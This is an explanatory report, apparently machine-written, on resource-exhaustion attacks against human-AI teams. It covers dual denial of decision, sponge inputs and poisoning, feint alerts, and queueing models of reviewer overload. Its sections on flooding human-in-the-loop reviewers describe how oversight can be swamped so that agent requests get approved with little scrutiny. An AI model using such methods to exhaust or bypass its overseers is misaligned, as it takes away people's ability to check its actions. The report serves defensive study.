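# Resource-exhaustion attacks on human-AI teams and their effect on joint decisions

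## What these attacks are and how they differ from other attacks on AI

A resource-exhaustion attack on a human-AI team uses up the computing power, time or attention that the team needs for its decisions, instead of directly forcing a wrong answer. In such a team, an AI system settles routine cases and one or more people decide the rest. Hospitals, border posts, lenders and security departments all use versions of this arrangement. It is vulnerable because people can decide only so many cases in an hour, and outsiders can often influence how many reach them.

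A company's mail filter is an example of a human-AI team. The AI gives each incoming message a score *p*, its estimate of the probability that the message is malicious. Under the filter's deferral rule, it delivers the message if *p* is below 0.1, blocks it if *p* is above 0.9, and escalates it to a security analyst if *p* is in between. The analyst, called the reviewer, opens the message, checks the sender and the links, and decides whether to block it. Since there are only two possible answers, the AI's confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The filter escalates whenever that confidence is below a threshold, here 0.9.

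An attacker can exhaust this team by sending so many messages that the servers fall behind. A few messages may have the same effect if each one requires far more computation than most messages of its length (researchers call these sponge inputs). The attacker can also write messages that score between 0.1 and 0.9, so that every one goes to the analyst.

These methods differ in whether they use up the servers' capacity or the analysts' time. A flood of crude spam with scores near 1 loads the servers and never reaches a person. Two hundred messages with scores near 0.5 barely load the servers but take the analysts most of a working day. A sponge input can do both if the company has a person review any message that takes too long to score.

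### Measuring the damage

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the measures. Suppose the filter handles 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are malicious. The AI blocks 75 of these itself and escalates the other 25, along with 175 harmless messages. The analysts' review capacity, meaning the number of messages they can decide with normal care, is 240 a day, and they recognise four in five of the malicious messages they read. An attacker then adds 200 harmless messages a day that the AI cannot settle, and the analysts work through the queue in no particular order.

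| | Ordinary day | First day of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Messages escalated | 200 | 400 |
| Malicious messages among them | 25 | 25 |
| Messages the analysts read | 200 | 240 |
| Malicious messages they read | 25 | 15 |
| Malicious messages they catch | 20 | 12 |
| Messages left undecided | 0 | 160 |

The attacker has increased the company's mail by only 2%, but utilisation (arriving escalations divided by review capacity) has risen from 83% to 167%. Above 100%, the backlog and the delay grow for as long as the attack lasts, so the 160 undecided messages become 320 after a second day.

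The hit rate is the share of real threats that the team catches. It falls from 80% to 48% among escalated messages, but only from 95% to 87% across all 100 malicious messages, including the 75 that the AI blocked alone. A manager who watches the overall figure could miss how far the reviewers' hit rate has fallen.

Precision, the share of escalated cases that are real, halves from 12.5% to 6.25%. The false alarm rate, the share of all alarms that are false, rises from 87.5% to just under 94% if each escalation counts as an alarm. This rate is easily confused with the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, which on the ordinary day is 175 out of 9,900, or less than 2%. A filter can therefore be right about nearly all harmless mail even when seven out of eight messages it sends to analysts are harmless.

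The table assumes that the analysts stay as good at their job as before, so all the loss comes from messages nobody opened. They could hurry through the whole queue instead, but in this example that helps only if they still recognise more than 48% of the malicious messages at the faster pace. There is a second kind of loss if the analysts develop alert fatigue, where a day of false alarms makes them slow down, take less care or stop responding. If their recognition rate fell from four in five to three in five, they would catch 9 of the 25 malicious messages instead of 12. Any study of these attacks has to distinguish the two losses, because extra staff would clear the backlog but might do little for the fatigue.

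### The dual denial of decision attack

*DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) introduced the name "dual denial of decision" (DDoD) for an attack on both the human and the AI in a team. The article presents it as an extension of the sponge attack from computing resources to human ones.

The definition assumes a classifier with a boundary between a positive and a negative class. A standard adversarial example crosses the boundary, so the model misclassifies it. A DDoD example stays in its class but moves into the low-confidence zone beside the boundary, which leads the system to refer the final decision to a person. Tag and colleagues add that displaying the low confidence may itself bias that person.

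Under this definition, a deferral rule seems to make exhaustion easier to achieve than deception, though the article does not draw this conclusion. In the mail filter example, if a harmless message scores 0.03, an attacker must push the score past 0.9 to get it wrongly blocked, but only to 0.1 to get it into the analyst's queue. A failed attempt at deception that reaches only 0.6 also sends the message to the analyst. Scores are only a rough guide to how much the attacker must change the message itself.

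Tag and colleagues distinguish an indirect form of the attack, in which the person steps in to resolve a problem with the AI, from a direct form that aims to deceive and mislead the person. They also sort human-AI teams by who has the last word and by whether the partnership consists of monitoring and collaboration or of instruction. This gives four kinds of team:

- A human supervises a computer, as in content moderation, airport security checks and passport control.
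- A computer supervises a human, as with antivirus software and driving safety systems.
- A human controls a computer, as when someone drives a car or flies a drone by remote control.
- A computer controls a human, as when software directs warehouse staff to the items they must pick.

They focus on asymmetric teams, where a person makes the final decision with support from an AI. Their reason is that an organisation under load can rent more computing power fairly easily but cannot do the same with trained clinicians or border officers.

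In the medical scenario, an AI reads diagnostic images and advises a clinician. The attack makes the predicted diagnosis less certain and makes the system highlight the wrong parts of the image. The clinician spends time on irrelevant regions and may order unnecessary or wrong tests, which leaves less time for treatment. A sudden drop in the confidence of a usually reliable system's predictions may also unsettle the clinician, who may call in a colleague whom other patients need.

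Automated border gates check a passport's authenticity, its chip and the traveller's biometric data, and refer doubtful cases to an officer. The gate's camera also captures whatever is behind the traveller. An attacker could therefore hijack an electronic advertising screen in the background, or buy space on it, and show images that disrupt the face recognition. The gates would then send large numbers of travellers to the officers' desks, and the airport would have to move staff from other sensitive areas.

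In the border scenario, the attack increases the number of escalations. In the clinic scenario, the doctor already sees every patient, so the number of cases stays the same but each one takes longer, which lowers review capacity. Both attacks raise utilisation, but a safeguard that counts referrals would detect only the attack on the border gates.

The remaining scenarios mostly follow the border pattern. A sticker beside a number plate makes a traffic camera's reading uncertain and forces a manual check. Decoys around a city make semi-automated cars repeatedly hand control back to their drivers. During an environmental disaster, emergency loan applications stuffed with risk-related keywords could occupy the human assessors while urgent cases wait. In the last scenario, a recommender system offers a shopper a list of nearly identical items, which makes choosing slow and tiring. This scenario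 fits the idea much less well, because no case is escalated to a human reviewer.

The article uses the word "dual" loosely. It aims to describe attacks that drain both computation and people, but its definition depends only on the model's confidence, and an input classified with low confidence may not take any more computation than one classified with high confidence. Only the border scenario mentions sponge inputs, which are designed to increase computation. Tag and colleagues concede that nobody has verified whether a single crafted input can affect the machine and the person at once. In practice, a DDoD attack may combine different inputs, some that require a lot of computation and others that are hard enough to classify that a human is needed.

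The article reports no experiment. The figure in the preprint lists four "measurable attack metrics" (inferior decisions, delayed responses, exacerbated attention and increased misclassification), but the researchers measured none of them. The first question on their list for future research is whether, and to what extent, human-AI teams are vulnerable. Their countermeasures are also only proposals. The article therefore offers a plausible mechanism and terms for describing these attacks, but estimating the size of the effect requires other work.

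### What wears a reviewer out

Tag and colleagues name three short-term states, lasting minutes to hours, through which the attack is supposed to affect the reviewer. One is vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention to a task. Citing earlier research, they write that performance declines significantly over tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, which would make the reviewer easier to deceive. An attacker who can keep a queue full for an hour may therefore benefit even if the reviewers clear it in time.

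Cognitive load is the mental demand of a task, and cognitive load theory divides it into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the problem, extrinsic load from how the information appears on the screen, and germane load from the person's effort to process it. An attacker could raise any of these. For instance, a message that is hard to judge adds intrinsic load, and a misplaced highlight on a medical image adds extrinsic load.

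Stress is the last of the three. A short burst of stress sharpens attention but also narrows it to whatever is causing the stress, leaving less for everything else. This narrowing matters most when an attacker has something to hide. Researchers call a harmless action that triggers an alert a "feint", and a stream of feints with real attacks hidden among them an "informational denial-of-service attack".

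These attacks can also erode users' trust in the AI, though more slowly. A system under attack produces many low-confidence results, some right and some wrong. Users may keep relying on it and make errors, or stop relying on it and lose its help. These problems also arise without an attacker, and psychologists have studied vigilance and workload in such settings for decades. But no one has tested whether an outsider can cause such a state on purpose, and for long enough to change what a team decides.

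### Adversarial examples, poisoning and ordinary denial of service

Adversarial examples and DDoD attacks both rely on small changes to inputs after the model is in use, and neither requires a part in its training. They differ in whether the attacker wants the AI to defer to a person. Someone trying to get malware past a filter needs the AI to be confidently wrong, because an uncertain score would bring in a person who might catch it, whereas a DDoD attacker wants the uncertain score. A team that lowers its escalation threshold to guard against confident mistakes therefore gives DDoD attackers a wider range of scores to aim for.

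That last sentence depends on which number an engineer calls the threshold. A more cautious mail filter requires 0.95 confidence instead of 0.9, so messages scoring from 0.05 to 0.95 go to the analyst.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts a small share of the training data, for example through a crowdsourcing platform or by planting samples where automated collectors will find them. The finished model then performs worse on inputs in general. A related method, the backdoor, trains the model to behave in a fixed way whenever a certain trigger appears. Retraining on clean data removes the cause in both cases, but it would do little against a DDoD attack, because a sound model can also be unsure about some cases.

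Ordinary denial of service is the most similar attack. It floods a service with more requests than it can handle, and the usual defence limits how many requests each sender may make. Sponge inputs get around such limits by increasing the computation each request needs rather than the number of requests. Inputs aimed at the reviewer also get around them, because 200 extra messages among 10,000 would hardly be noticeable in the traffic. Adding servers, the other standard remedy, would not shorten the analysts' queue.

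### Names in the threat catalogues

Security teams tend to plan around published lists of threats. One such list is ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The ATLAS technique closest to the attacks in this report is *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, named after the metal strips that aircraft drop to clutter enemy radar. Attackers send data that increases the number of detections, and analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. The current description also covers AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. An attacker can burden these agents with trivial events for the audit log or with actions that need human review.

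MITRE has separate entries for attacks on computing resources. *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests and inputs that demand heavy, useless computation. *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of otherwise normal queries that overwhelm a system's capacity and raise its operating costs. ATLAS classifies it as an attack meant to cause financial harm.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) dates the chaff entry to May 2021, about a year and a half before the DDoD preprint, so exhausting the reviewers through the AI was a listed technique before it had an academic name. The same data file gives each technique a maturity level based on the evidence behind it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

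MITRE rates chaff data and excessive queries as "Feasible" and denial of AI service as "Demonstrated". The rating for excessive queries seems low, since the attack simply floods a system with queries. The ratings probably reflect the evidence MITRE has on file more than how often such attacks occur.

A second catalogue, *Agentic AI* (2025), comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It lists 17 threats to AI agents and, like the first, has separate entries for attacks on the machine and on the person. T4, "Resource Overload", covers attacks on an agent's computing power, memory and outside services. In one scenario, specially crafted inputs force an AI security system into such heavy analysis that it detects real threats late. T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", covers attacks that flood the people who oversee agents with requests to intervene. OWASP expects this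 to lead to rushed approvals and less scrutiny, but it describes its T10 scenarios in general terms and cites no incidents for them.

A tired reviewer also fails differently under T10. In the mail filter, an exhausted analyst leaves malicious messages unread in the queue. When an agent asks permission before it acts, a worn-out reviewer may approve requests just to clear the queue. Delay gives a team using such an agent some protection, because the agent does not act without approval, but in the hospital and the mail filter delay is part of the harm.

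Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg took a more systematic approach. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight as if it were an IT application and searches it for weaknesses with STRIDE, a standard checklist of six classes of threat. One class is denial of service, under which the paper describes floods of traffic against the IT system that supports the overseers, software flaws that shut this system down, and attacks on the overseers' network that prevent them from intervening in the AI.

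One example is an AI that reads retinal scans. Ransomware or an attack on the clinic's network would disable the oversight software. The scanner could still run alone for emergency examinations, but without effective human oversight.

The summary table lists the AI system and the oversight IT system as the parts that denial of service affects. It leaves out the overseers and their attention, although it lists personnel under three other classes. The paper mentions fatigue only in its background discussion, as something that can impair an overseer's self-control. Yet in the diagram behind the analysis, the AI sends its operating data to the overseers and users can send them reports directly, and a flood could take either path. Ditz and colleagues call their list a starting point, and the omission probably follows from modelling people as a component of an IT system. An organisation that worked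 from this list would monitor its network for unusual traffic, but its reviewers could still fall days behind while every server ran normally.

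## Formal models of overload

How far reviewers fall behind during an attack depends heavily on how busy they were before it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives simple formulas for the delay. The example below applies them to a small team, using invented figures.

### How a few inputs create a long queue

An AI system receives 2,000 inputs a day and escalates 5% of them, or 100 cases, to five human reviewers. Each reviewer spends four hours a day on these cases and takes ten minutes per case, so the team can review 120 cases a day. Its utilisation is therefore 83%.

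The simplest formula treats the five reviewers as one very fast reviewer. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are quick and a few take very long. The average time between a case's arrival and its decision is then:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

On an ordinary day the average delay is 1/(120 − 100), or 1/20 of a review day. A review day lasts four hours, so this is 12 minutes. If an attacker adds 15 escalations, the delay rises to 1/(120 − 115), or 1/5 of a review day, which is 48 minutes. A 15% increase in cases quadruples the delay because the delay depends on spare capacity, which falls from 20 cases to 5. At 120 cases a day there would be no spare capacity, and the backlog would grow without limit.

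If the AI escalates 80% of crafted inputs, the attacker needs 19 of them, less than 1% of the day's traffic, to add 15 escalations.

Five reviewers who each need ten minutes per review behave slightly differently from one who needs two. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for keeping AI agents within set rules, uses a formula for several reviewers who share a queue. The average wait before a review starts is the probability that all the reviewers are busy, divided by the team's spare capacity, which is its capacity minus the arrival rate. In the example, this wait rises from about 7 minutes to about 43. This formula and the one for a single reviewer both divide by spare capacity, so both give a delay that grows steeply as the team approaches its limit.

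These are long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity can take weeks to reach them. A one-day attack would usually cause a shorter delay, unless the attacker sent all the cases at once. Fifteen cases arriving together would put half an hour of work ahead of the next case.

### Choosing what to do with the excess

If the attacker sends 100 crafted inputs a day, adding 80 escalations, the team receives 180 cases but can handle only 120. Utilisation is then 150%, and 60 cases a day exceed the team's capacity.

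Ten of the day's escalated cases are real threats. The reviewers catch 90% of the threats they examine with full care, so on an ordinary day they catch nine. During the attack, the number they catch depends on how the team handles the excess cases.

| Response | Calculation | Real threats caught |
|---|---|---|
| Let the excess lapse | 10 × 120/180 × 90% | 6 |
| Review everything faster, with a hit rate of 75% | 10 × 75% | 7.5 |
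| Let the AI settle the excess, and assume it is right half the time | 6 + 10 × 60/180 × 50% | about 7.7 |

Reviewing every case leaves 6 minutes and 40 seconds for each. Doing so is better than letting the excess lapse only if the hit rate at that speed stays above 60%.

Letting the AI decide does slightly better in the table, but the table leaves out harmless cases that are wrongly blocked. An AI that is right half the time would block about 28 of these a day, 15 of them from ordinary users. It would be deciding the same inputs it had earlier found too uncertain to settle. If the attacker has also disguised the real threats, its accuracy on those could be well below half.

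Hiring more reviewers would help, but an attacker can easily cancel the gain. A sixth reviewer adds 24 cases a day to the team's capacity, and 30 more crafted inputs use that up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper about institutions that have to check AI-written submissions, likewise argues in general terms that hiring raises review capacity linearly at best, while the load on reviewers can grow at a compound rate.

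The organisation must also decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. Besanson's design refuses the action by default. In one example, an AI agent must wait for a manager's decision before issuing a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if the manager doesn't decide within 600 seconds. Besanson argues that approving such orders by default would make escalation meaningless whenever the reviewers were busy.

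The rule stops an attacker from using a flood to push a fraudulent order through, but the same flood would block genuine orders. The team in the worked example would face this problem well before it was overloaded, since 15 extra escalations raise the average wait to 43 minutes.

### When a slow AI fills the reviewers' queue

The attacks so far have needed inputs that confuse the AI. If a person reviews every case that exceeds a time limit, attackers can also fill the queue with sponge inputs.

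In the example, the AI normally settles 1,900 cases a day alone. Suppose sponge inputs slow it so much that 10% of these cases time out. The reviewers then receive 190 cases on top of their usual 100, and their utilisation reaches 242%. Most of the additional cases would be easy, but even if each took only five minutes, the day's work would total 1,950 minutes, which exceeds the team's 1,200.

Ordinary users would have sent nearly all of those 190 cases. A reviewer who looked for suspicious content would find nothing, because the attack consists of the few inputs that are holding up the servers. Tag and colleagues were unsure whether a single crafted input could affect the machine and the person at once. With this kind of time limit it could, even if the AI were fully confident about every case it finished.

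### Long cases and hurried reviews

An attacker can also overload a team with a small number of slow cases. The five reviewers together have 200 spare minutes a day. Four 50-minute cases would use up that time, as would twenty ordinary cases.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a general formula that covers both kinds of attack. If *ρ* is utilisation and *c*² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean), then:

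mean wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × mean review time

When review times are exponential, *c*² equals 1, and adding the review time to the wait gives the simple formula used above. The middle term means that unpredictable review times lengthen the queue even when the average review takes no longer. If *c*² rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, the wait doubles.

Bartolucci and Vivo study why a workplace can slow down after it adopts an AI that saves time on the average task. They do not consider attackers. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of cases an error escapes the check and comes back later as extra work. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours. But the few tasks that come back take so long that waits are longer than under manual work if the manual team's utilisation was below about 76%.

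The time saved in this example is also easily lost. The figures imply that each escaped error adds about 2.3 hours of work. If the share of escaped errors rose from 15% to just over 21%, the AI would save no human time. An attacker could therefore exhaust the team without sending more cases, by making the AI's mistakes slightly harder to spot.

Congestion also affects how carefully people check. In the second part of the model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and examines it only if the risk is above a threshold:

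review threshold = cost of review time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

Time spent reviewing one draft delays everyone else in the queue. As the queue grows, this delay increases, so the threshold for review rises and more drafts pass unchecked.

Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with a workplace where risky drafts become more common. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, but the threshold for checking a draft triples, from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error is therefore no longer checked. According to their formula, even a draft with a 50% chance of error gets only about a quarter of its former review time.

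Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the reviewers do what is best for the whole queue, and the drop in scrutiny follows from that assumption, not from fatigue or carelessness. Rest breaks would therefore not prevent it. An attacker who made many cases look risky could get some moderately risky ones approved with little scrutiny, even though the reviewers followed a sensible policy throughout.

Medical diagnosis involves a similar choice, since another test improves accuracy but keeps other patients waiting. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, model a clinician who runs a series of imperfect tests on each patient and updates the probability of disease after each one. The best policy is to keep testing while this probability lies within a certain interval. In an invented example, the clinician might keep testing between 5% and 95% on a quiet day, but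 only between 20% and 80% on a busy one.

Alizamir and colleagues find that the interval should narrow as the queue grows, and also when patients are more ambiguous, meaning that the clinician is close to indifferent between the two diagnoses before any test. With a long queue, it is sometimes best to give a diagnosis that the test results contradict. These findings do not hold when no patients are waiting.

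A DDoD attack creates both conditions by lengthening the queue with cases that the AI cannot classify. In the model, each condition is a reason to stop testing sooner. The comparison is loose, because the model gives all patients the same starting probability, whereas an attack mixes ambiguous cases with ordinary ones. Still, it suggests that a well-run clinic under attack would become slower and less accurate, and that accepting the lower accuracy would be the right choice given the queue.

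### The informational denial-of-service model

The queue formulas describe how many threats reviewers miss on average, but not an attacker who sends feints to draw attention away from a particular attack. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, defined this kind of feint attack and built a first model of it, which they developed further in *RADAMS* (2021).

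One example is set in the control room of a nuclear power plant. An attacker keeps trying to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the reactor's temperature. The failed logins trigger so many alerts that the operators do not respond to the temperature sensors in time.

The model starts with a random sequence of attacks. Each attack is either a feint or real and has a target, such as a data centre or the controllers that run the machinery. The type and target of the next attack, and the time until it occurs, depend on the type and target of the current one, which makes the sequence a Markov renewal process. In the simulations, a real attack follows a feint after six seconds on average, and one feint follows another after 15 seconds.

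Every attack triggers an alert with a label that shows where the alert came from and how serious the damage could be, but not whether the attack is real. The system is more likely to give feints a low-criticality label and real attacks a high-criticality one, though it often makes mistakes.

An operator then inspects some of the alerts. The operator may dismiss an alert as a feint, pass it to a senior analyst as a real attack, stop inspecting it without reaching an answer, or never open it. A high-criticality alert takes about 8 seconds to inspect if it is a feint and 20 seconds if it is real. More experienced operators need less time.

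In Huang and Zhu's model, each alert that arrives during an inspection adds to the operator's stress. The effect of this stress follows the Yerkes–Dodson law, a psychological rule from 1908 that people perform best under moderate stress. Operators work efficiently until the number of new alerts passes a threshold, which is higher for experts, and then become less efficient with each further alert. At half efficiency, 20 seconds of inspection achieves as much as 10 seconds at full efficiency. Operators may also switch to a new alert before finishing the inspection.

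#### The product principle of attention

For one special case, Huang and Zhu derive an exact result. They consider an operator who drops the current inspection whenever a new alert appears. Alerts arrive at random at an average rate *β*, and an inspection takes a time *d*. The operator finishes only if no new alert arrives during that time, and the probability of this is *e*^(−*βd*). (The full formula also allows for alerts that are too difficult for the operator to judge at all.)

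The probability that an operator finishes an inspection depends only on *βd*, the product of the arrival rate and the inspection time. Huang and Zhu call this the product principle of attention. For a single operator, *βd* is utilisation. An attacker gains as much by making alerts take twice as long to inspect as by sending twice as many. If an inspection takes 20 seconds and alerts arrive every 20 seconds on average, the operator finishes 37% of inspections. If they arrive every 10 seconds, the operator finishes 14%.

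#### Playing down some of the alerts

Huang and Zhu propose a safeguard called RADAMS, software that makes some alerts less noticeable, for instance by muting their sound or showing them in a lighter colour. Each time the operator starts an inspection, the software determines whether to play down the next one, two or three alerts, or none. Their earlier version instead highlighted selected alerts at intervals.

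The product principle helps explain when this is worthwhile. Suppose the software hides three alerts completely after each one the operator opens. With alerts every 20 seconds, the chance of finishing an inspection rises from 37% to 98%. But the operator opens only one alert in four, so completes 0.98 inspections for every four alerts instead of 1.47. With alerts every 10 seconds, completed inspections per four alerts rise from 0.54 to 0.86. By this count, hiding three alerts helps an overloaded operator and harms one who could nearly keep up.

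In practice, the software would lack information on how often attacks arrive and how easily a particular operator becomes overloaded, so it learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The simulation credits it with $500 when the operator identifies a real attack on physical equipment and $100 when the attack is on computers, and deducts $300 for each alert the operator leaves unfinished or unopened. Huang and Zhu based these amounts on analysts' salaries and estimated losses.

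Risk here is the expected cost of current and future inspections, with later costs counting for less. In the simulation, the learned strategy reduced this risk by 20%, from $1,527 to $1,221, for high-criticality alerts from physical equipment, and by about 16% for each of the other three kinds of alert.

The software produced these results by playing down the next three alerts regardless of the label. Three was the most the simulation allowed, so a higher limit might have worked even better. The labels mattered more as Huang and Zhu raised the cost of an unfinished alert. The software then played down fewer of the alerts that followed a low-criticality one, and eventually none. The benefit was around $200 for operators who lost efficiency at the first distraction and about $50 for those who could cope with two.

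An attacker who knew about a fixed strategy of this kind could send a feint, wait for the operator to open it, and launch the real attack while the software was playing down the next three alerts. Huang and Zhu's simulations vary how often attacks arrive and how many are feints, but they do not include an attacker who exploits the strategy in this way.

#### The attacker's budget

Sending more attacks increases the risk to the organisation, but it also costs the attacker more. Huang and Zhu call this the attacker's dilemma. They assume that each real attack costs $0.04 to generate and each feint costs less. On these assumptions, the total cost rises in proportion to the frequency of attacks, although they describe it as rising exponentially.

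The dilemma is not severe at these prices. In one simulation, the attacker's budget of $270 for a 24-hour shift would pay for 6,750 real attacks. The model also assumes that the attacker has already broken into the plant's systems, which would probably be the expensive part.

The budget affects the best mix of feints and real attacks. If a feint costs half as much as a real attack, the attacker does the most damage by sending about equal numbers of each, which Huang and Zhu call a half-truth strategy. If a feint costs a tenth as much, more feints always increase the risk. The same $270 would then pay for about 35,500 attacks, nine out of ten of them feints, or one attack every two and a half seconds.

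RADAMS reduced the risk by up to 20% against milder attacks, but not at all when feints took few resources to launch and made up more than 80% of attacks. This is a serious limitation, because an attacker would normally want to use many such feints.

### Reliance on an AI under attack

Many reviewers decide how far to trust an AI's answer, which the operators in Huang and Zhu's model do not. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. They then modeled how a person's reliance on an AI changes over a series of tasks. Although the attacker in their model tries to cause wrong answers rather than exhaustion, the model is relevant because it describes what happens when an attack leads people to take decisions back from the AI.

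The person has a reliance score, which changes after every task:

new reliance = *α* × old reliance + (1 − *α*) × latest assessment

The latest assessment reflects how well the AI seems to have performed. It can also include the person's self-confidence and the risk, complexity and urgency of the task. The person accepts the AI's answer if reliance is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. In the main simulations, *α* is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and reliance starts at 0.8. The person is right 90% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time when it is not under attack. Attacks can change the AI's answers but never mislead the person directly.

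In a hypothetical example, an attacker can strike once in ten tasks, and a single bad result is enough to end the person's reliance on the AI. If the attack comes at the last task, the team makes 2.8 errors on average, one from the attack and 1.8 from the AI's normal mistakes on the other nine tasks. If it comes at the first task, the person takes over and the team makes 1.9 errors. Without any attack, the team would have made 2. The early attack therefore leaves the team slightly better off, because the person stops relying on the AI, which is less accurate than they are.

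That conclusion holds only if the person has time for nine more decisions. The model has no queue, so taking over from the AI adds no delay. For a team near full capacity, losing trust in the AI would have the same effect as a flood of escalations, even if the attacker sent nothing further.

Fan and colleagues simulated between zero and ten attacks and found that two did the most damage. With more attacks, the person stopped relying on the AI, so manipulating its answers no longer had any effect. Attacks were most effective on the first and last tasks. The researchers explain that correct answers in between restore the person's reliance on the AI, so the person accepts its final, manipulated answer.

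This explanation is hard to reconcile with the numbers in their closer analysis of two attacks. A task without an attack gets a score of 0.7, which is also the threshold. Once reliance has fallen below 0.7, averaging it with these scores brings it closer to the threshold but never up to it, unless factors such as urgency also raise it. The exact timing is therefore much less certain than the general point that an attacker loses influence when people stop listening to the AI.

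Fan and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the human and the AI between 20% and 80%. Attacks succeeded most when both were low, but human accuracy had more influence. A lower reliance threshold, which makes people quicker to accept the AI's answers, also made the team more vulnerable.

Human accuracy matters partly because of how the model works. Repeated attacks soon leave most decisions to the human, whom the attacks cannot fool, so most results depend on the human's accuracy. If the finding holds in practice, wearing out reviewers could do more damage than making the AI less accurate. The model cannot be used to test this, because it holds human accuracy constant regardless of how many decisions the human takes over.

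### Assumptions about people

None of these models involved real reviewers. Researchers had to assume how people would behave, and the results depend on those assumptions. Huang and Zhu's operators become less efficient under a flood of alerts because a rule in the model makes them so. The simulations can show the consequences of such a rule, but not whether operators in a real control room follow it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own model, which uses fixed rules for reliance even though real reliance varies much more between people and situations.

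Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the practical advice. In the worked example, reviewing everything faster beats letting the excess lapse if the hit rate at the faster pace is 75%, but not if it is 55%. The queue formula is valid at either rate, so only measurements of people working at speed can show which is closer to the truth.

Unlike Huang and Zhu's model, the models of checking and diagnosis assume that reviewers never become stressed and always respond to the queue in the best possible way. But in the laboratory experiment in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, people adjusted too little to the queue's length, stopping their tests too early when it was short and too late when it was long. An attack on people like these may cause longer delays than the models predict, because they would keep testing after the model's clinician had moved on to the next patient.

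## Laboratory attacks on the AI component

Models of overload are based on the assumption that an attacker can write inputs that slow the AI down or leave it unsure. Computer scientists have tested both kinds of input on working AI models, though almost always without a human reviewer. Most of this research concerns slow inputs, but attacks that make the AI unsure are closer to a DDoD attack.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they know its structure and parameters (the numbers it learned in training). In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe the model's answers, response time or energy use.

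### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word breaks into several. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "athazagoraphobia", which is four tokens. With one wrong letter it becomes seven, so the model has nearly twice as much to process for a word of the same length.

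The length of the answer can matter even more. A translation model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. An input that leads to a long answer therefore takes far more computation than one of the same length that leads to a short answer.

Attackers have less scope to increase the amount of computation an image classifier does. These models usually scale every picture to a fixed size and return a single label, so the number of steps hardly changes. But many of a network's artificial neurons output zero for any given image, a property called activation sparsity, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An image that activates more neurons reduces that saving.

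### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge inputs, which they called "sponge examples". They fixed the length of the input and searched for the text that made the model use the most resources. Their program started with random texts, kept the tenth with the highest resource use, combined and altered these, and repeated the process many times. It estimated resource use from the number of operations when it had white-box access to the model, and used measured time or energy when it had black-box access.

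They tested attacks on seven language tasks with white-box access. The table gives the processing time on a graphics processor for four of the tasks, relative to natural text of the same length.

| Task | Random text | Sponge input |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10 times | 21 times |
| Translating English into French | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |
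| Translating English into German (2018 model) | 1.2 times | 26 times |

The paper's headline figure, a 30-fold increase in time and energy, therefore describes only the most vulnerable tasks. A mail filter that returns a score should be less vulnerable than a translator because it has no long answer to write, but short output is not reliable protection. In the pronoun task, the model only has to pick an answer, yet random text alone slowed it tenfold. An attacker who knew nothing about the model could have done about half the damage this way.

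Sponge inputs lost much of their effect when the researchers reused them on other translation models without a new search, but they still increased time and energy use by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3.

The best-known result comes from a black-box attack on Microsoft Azure's translation service. Inputs of only 50 characters raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers sent about 200,000 queries, one at a time and at night to limit the disruption, so the test shows how long the attacker's own requests took but not whether other customers had to wait.

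The translator also gave these outputs confidence scores above 0.9. A deferral rule based only on confidence would not have escalated them, so in a human-AI team they would have reached a reviewer only if the system also had a time limit.

Image classifiers were much harder to slow down. Sponge images raised energy use by only 1–3% on a simulated chip, and the differences were too small to observe reliably on graphics processors. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes simpler attacks that work about as well and take a fraction of the computing time to prepare. The small effect on image classifiers is a problem for the idea of a dual attack, because Tag and colleagues' clinic and border scenarios both depend on image models.

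Systems that locate objects in a picture have an extra weakness because they first propose many overlapping boxes and then discard the duplicates. An attack called Phantom Sponges greatly increases the number of boxes, so discarding duplicates takes longer even though the network runs at its normal speed.

### Sponge poisoning and spiking networks

A sponge example slows only the input that contains it. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, instead tampered with training so that the finished model would spend more energy on every input. The attacker trains the model to minimise:

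prediction error on all the training data − *λ* × neuron activity on the poisoned samples

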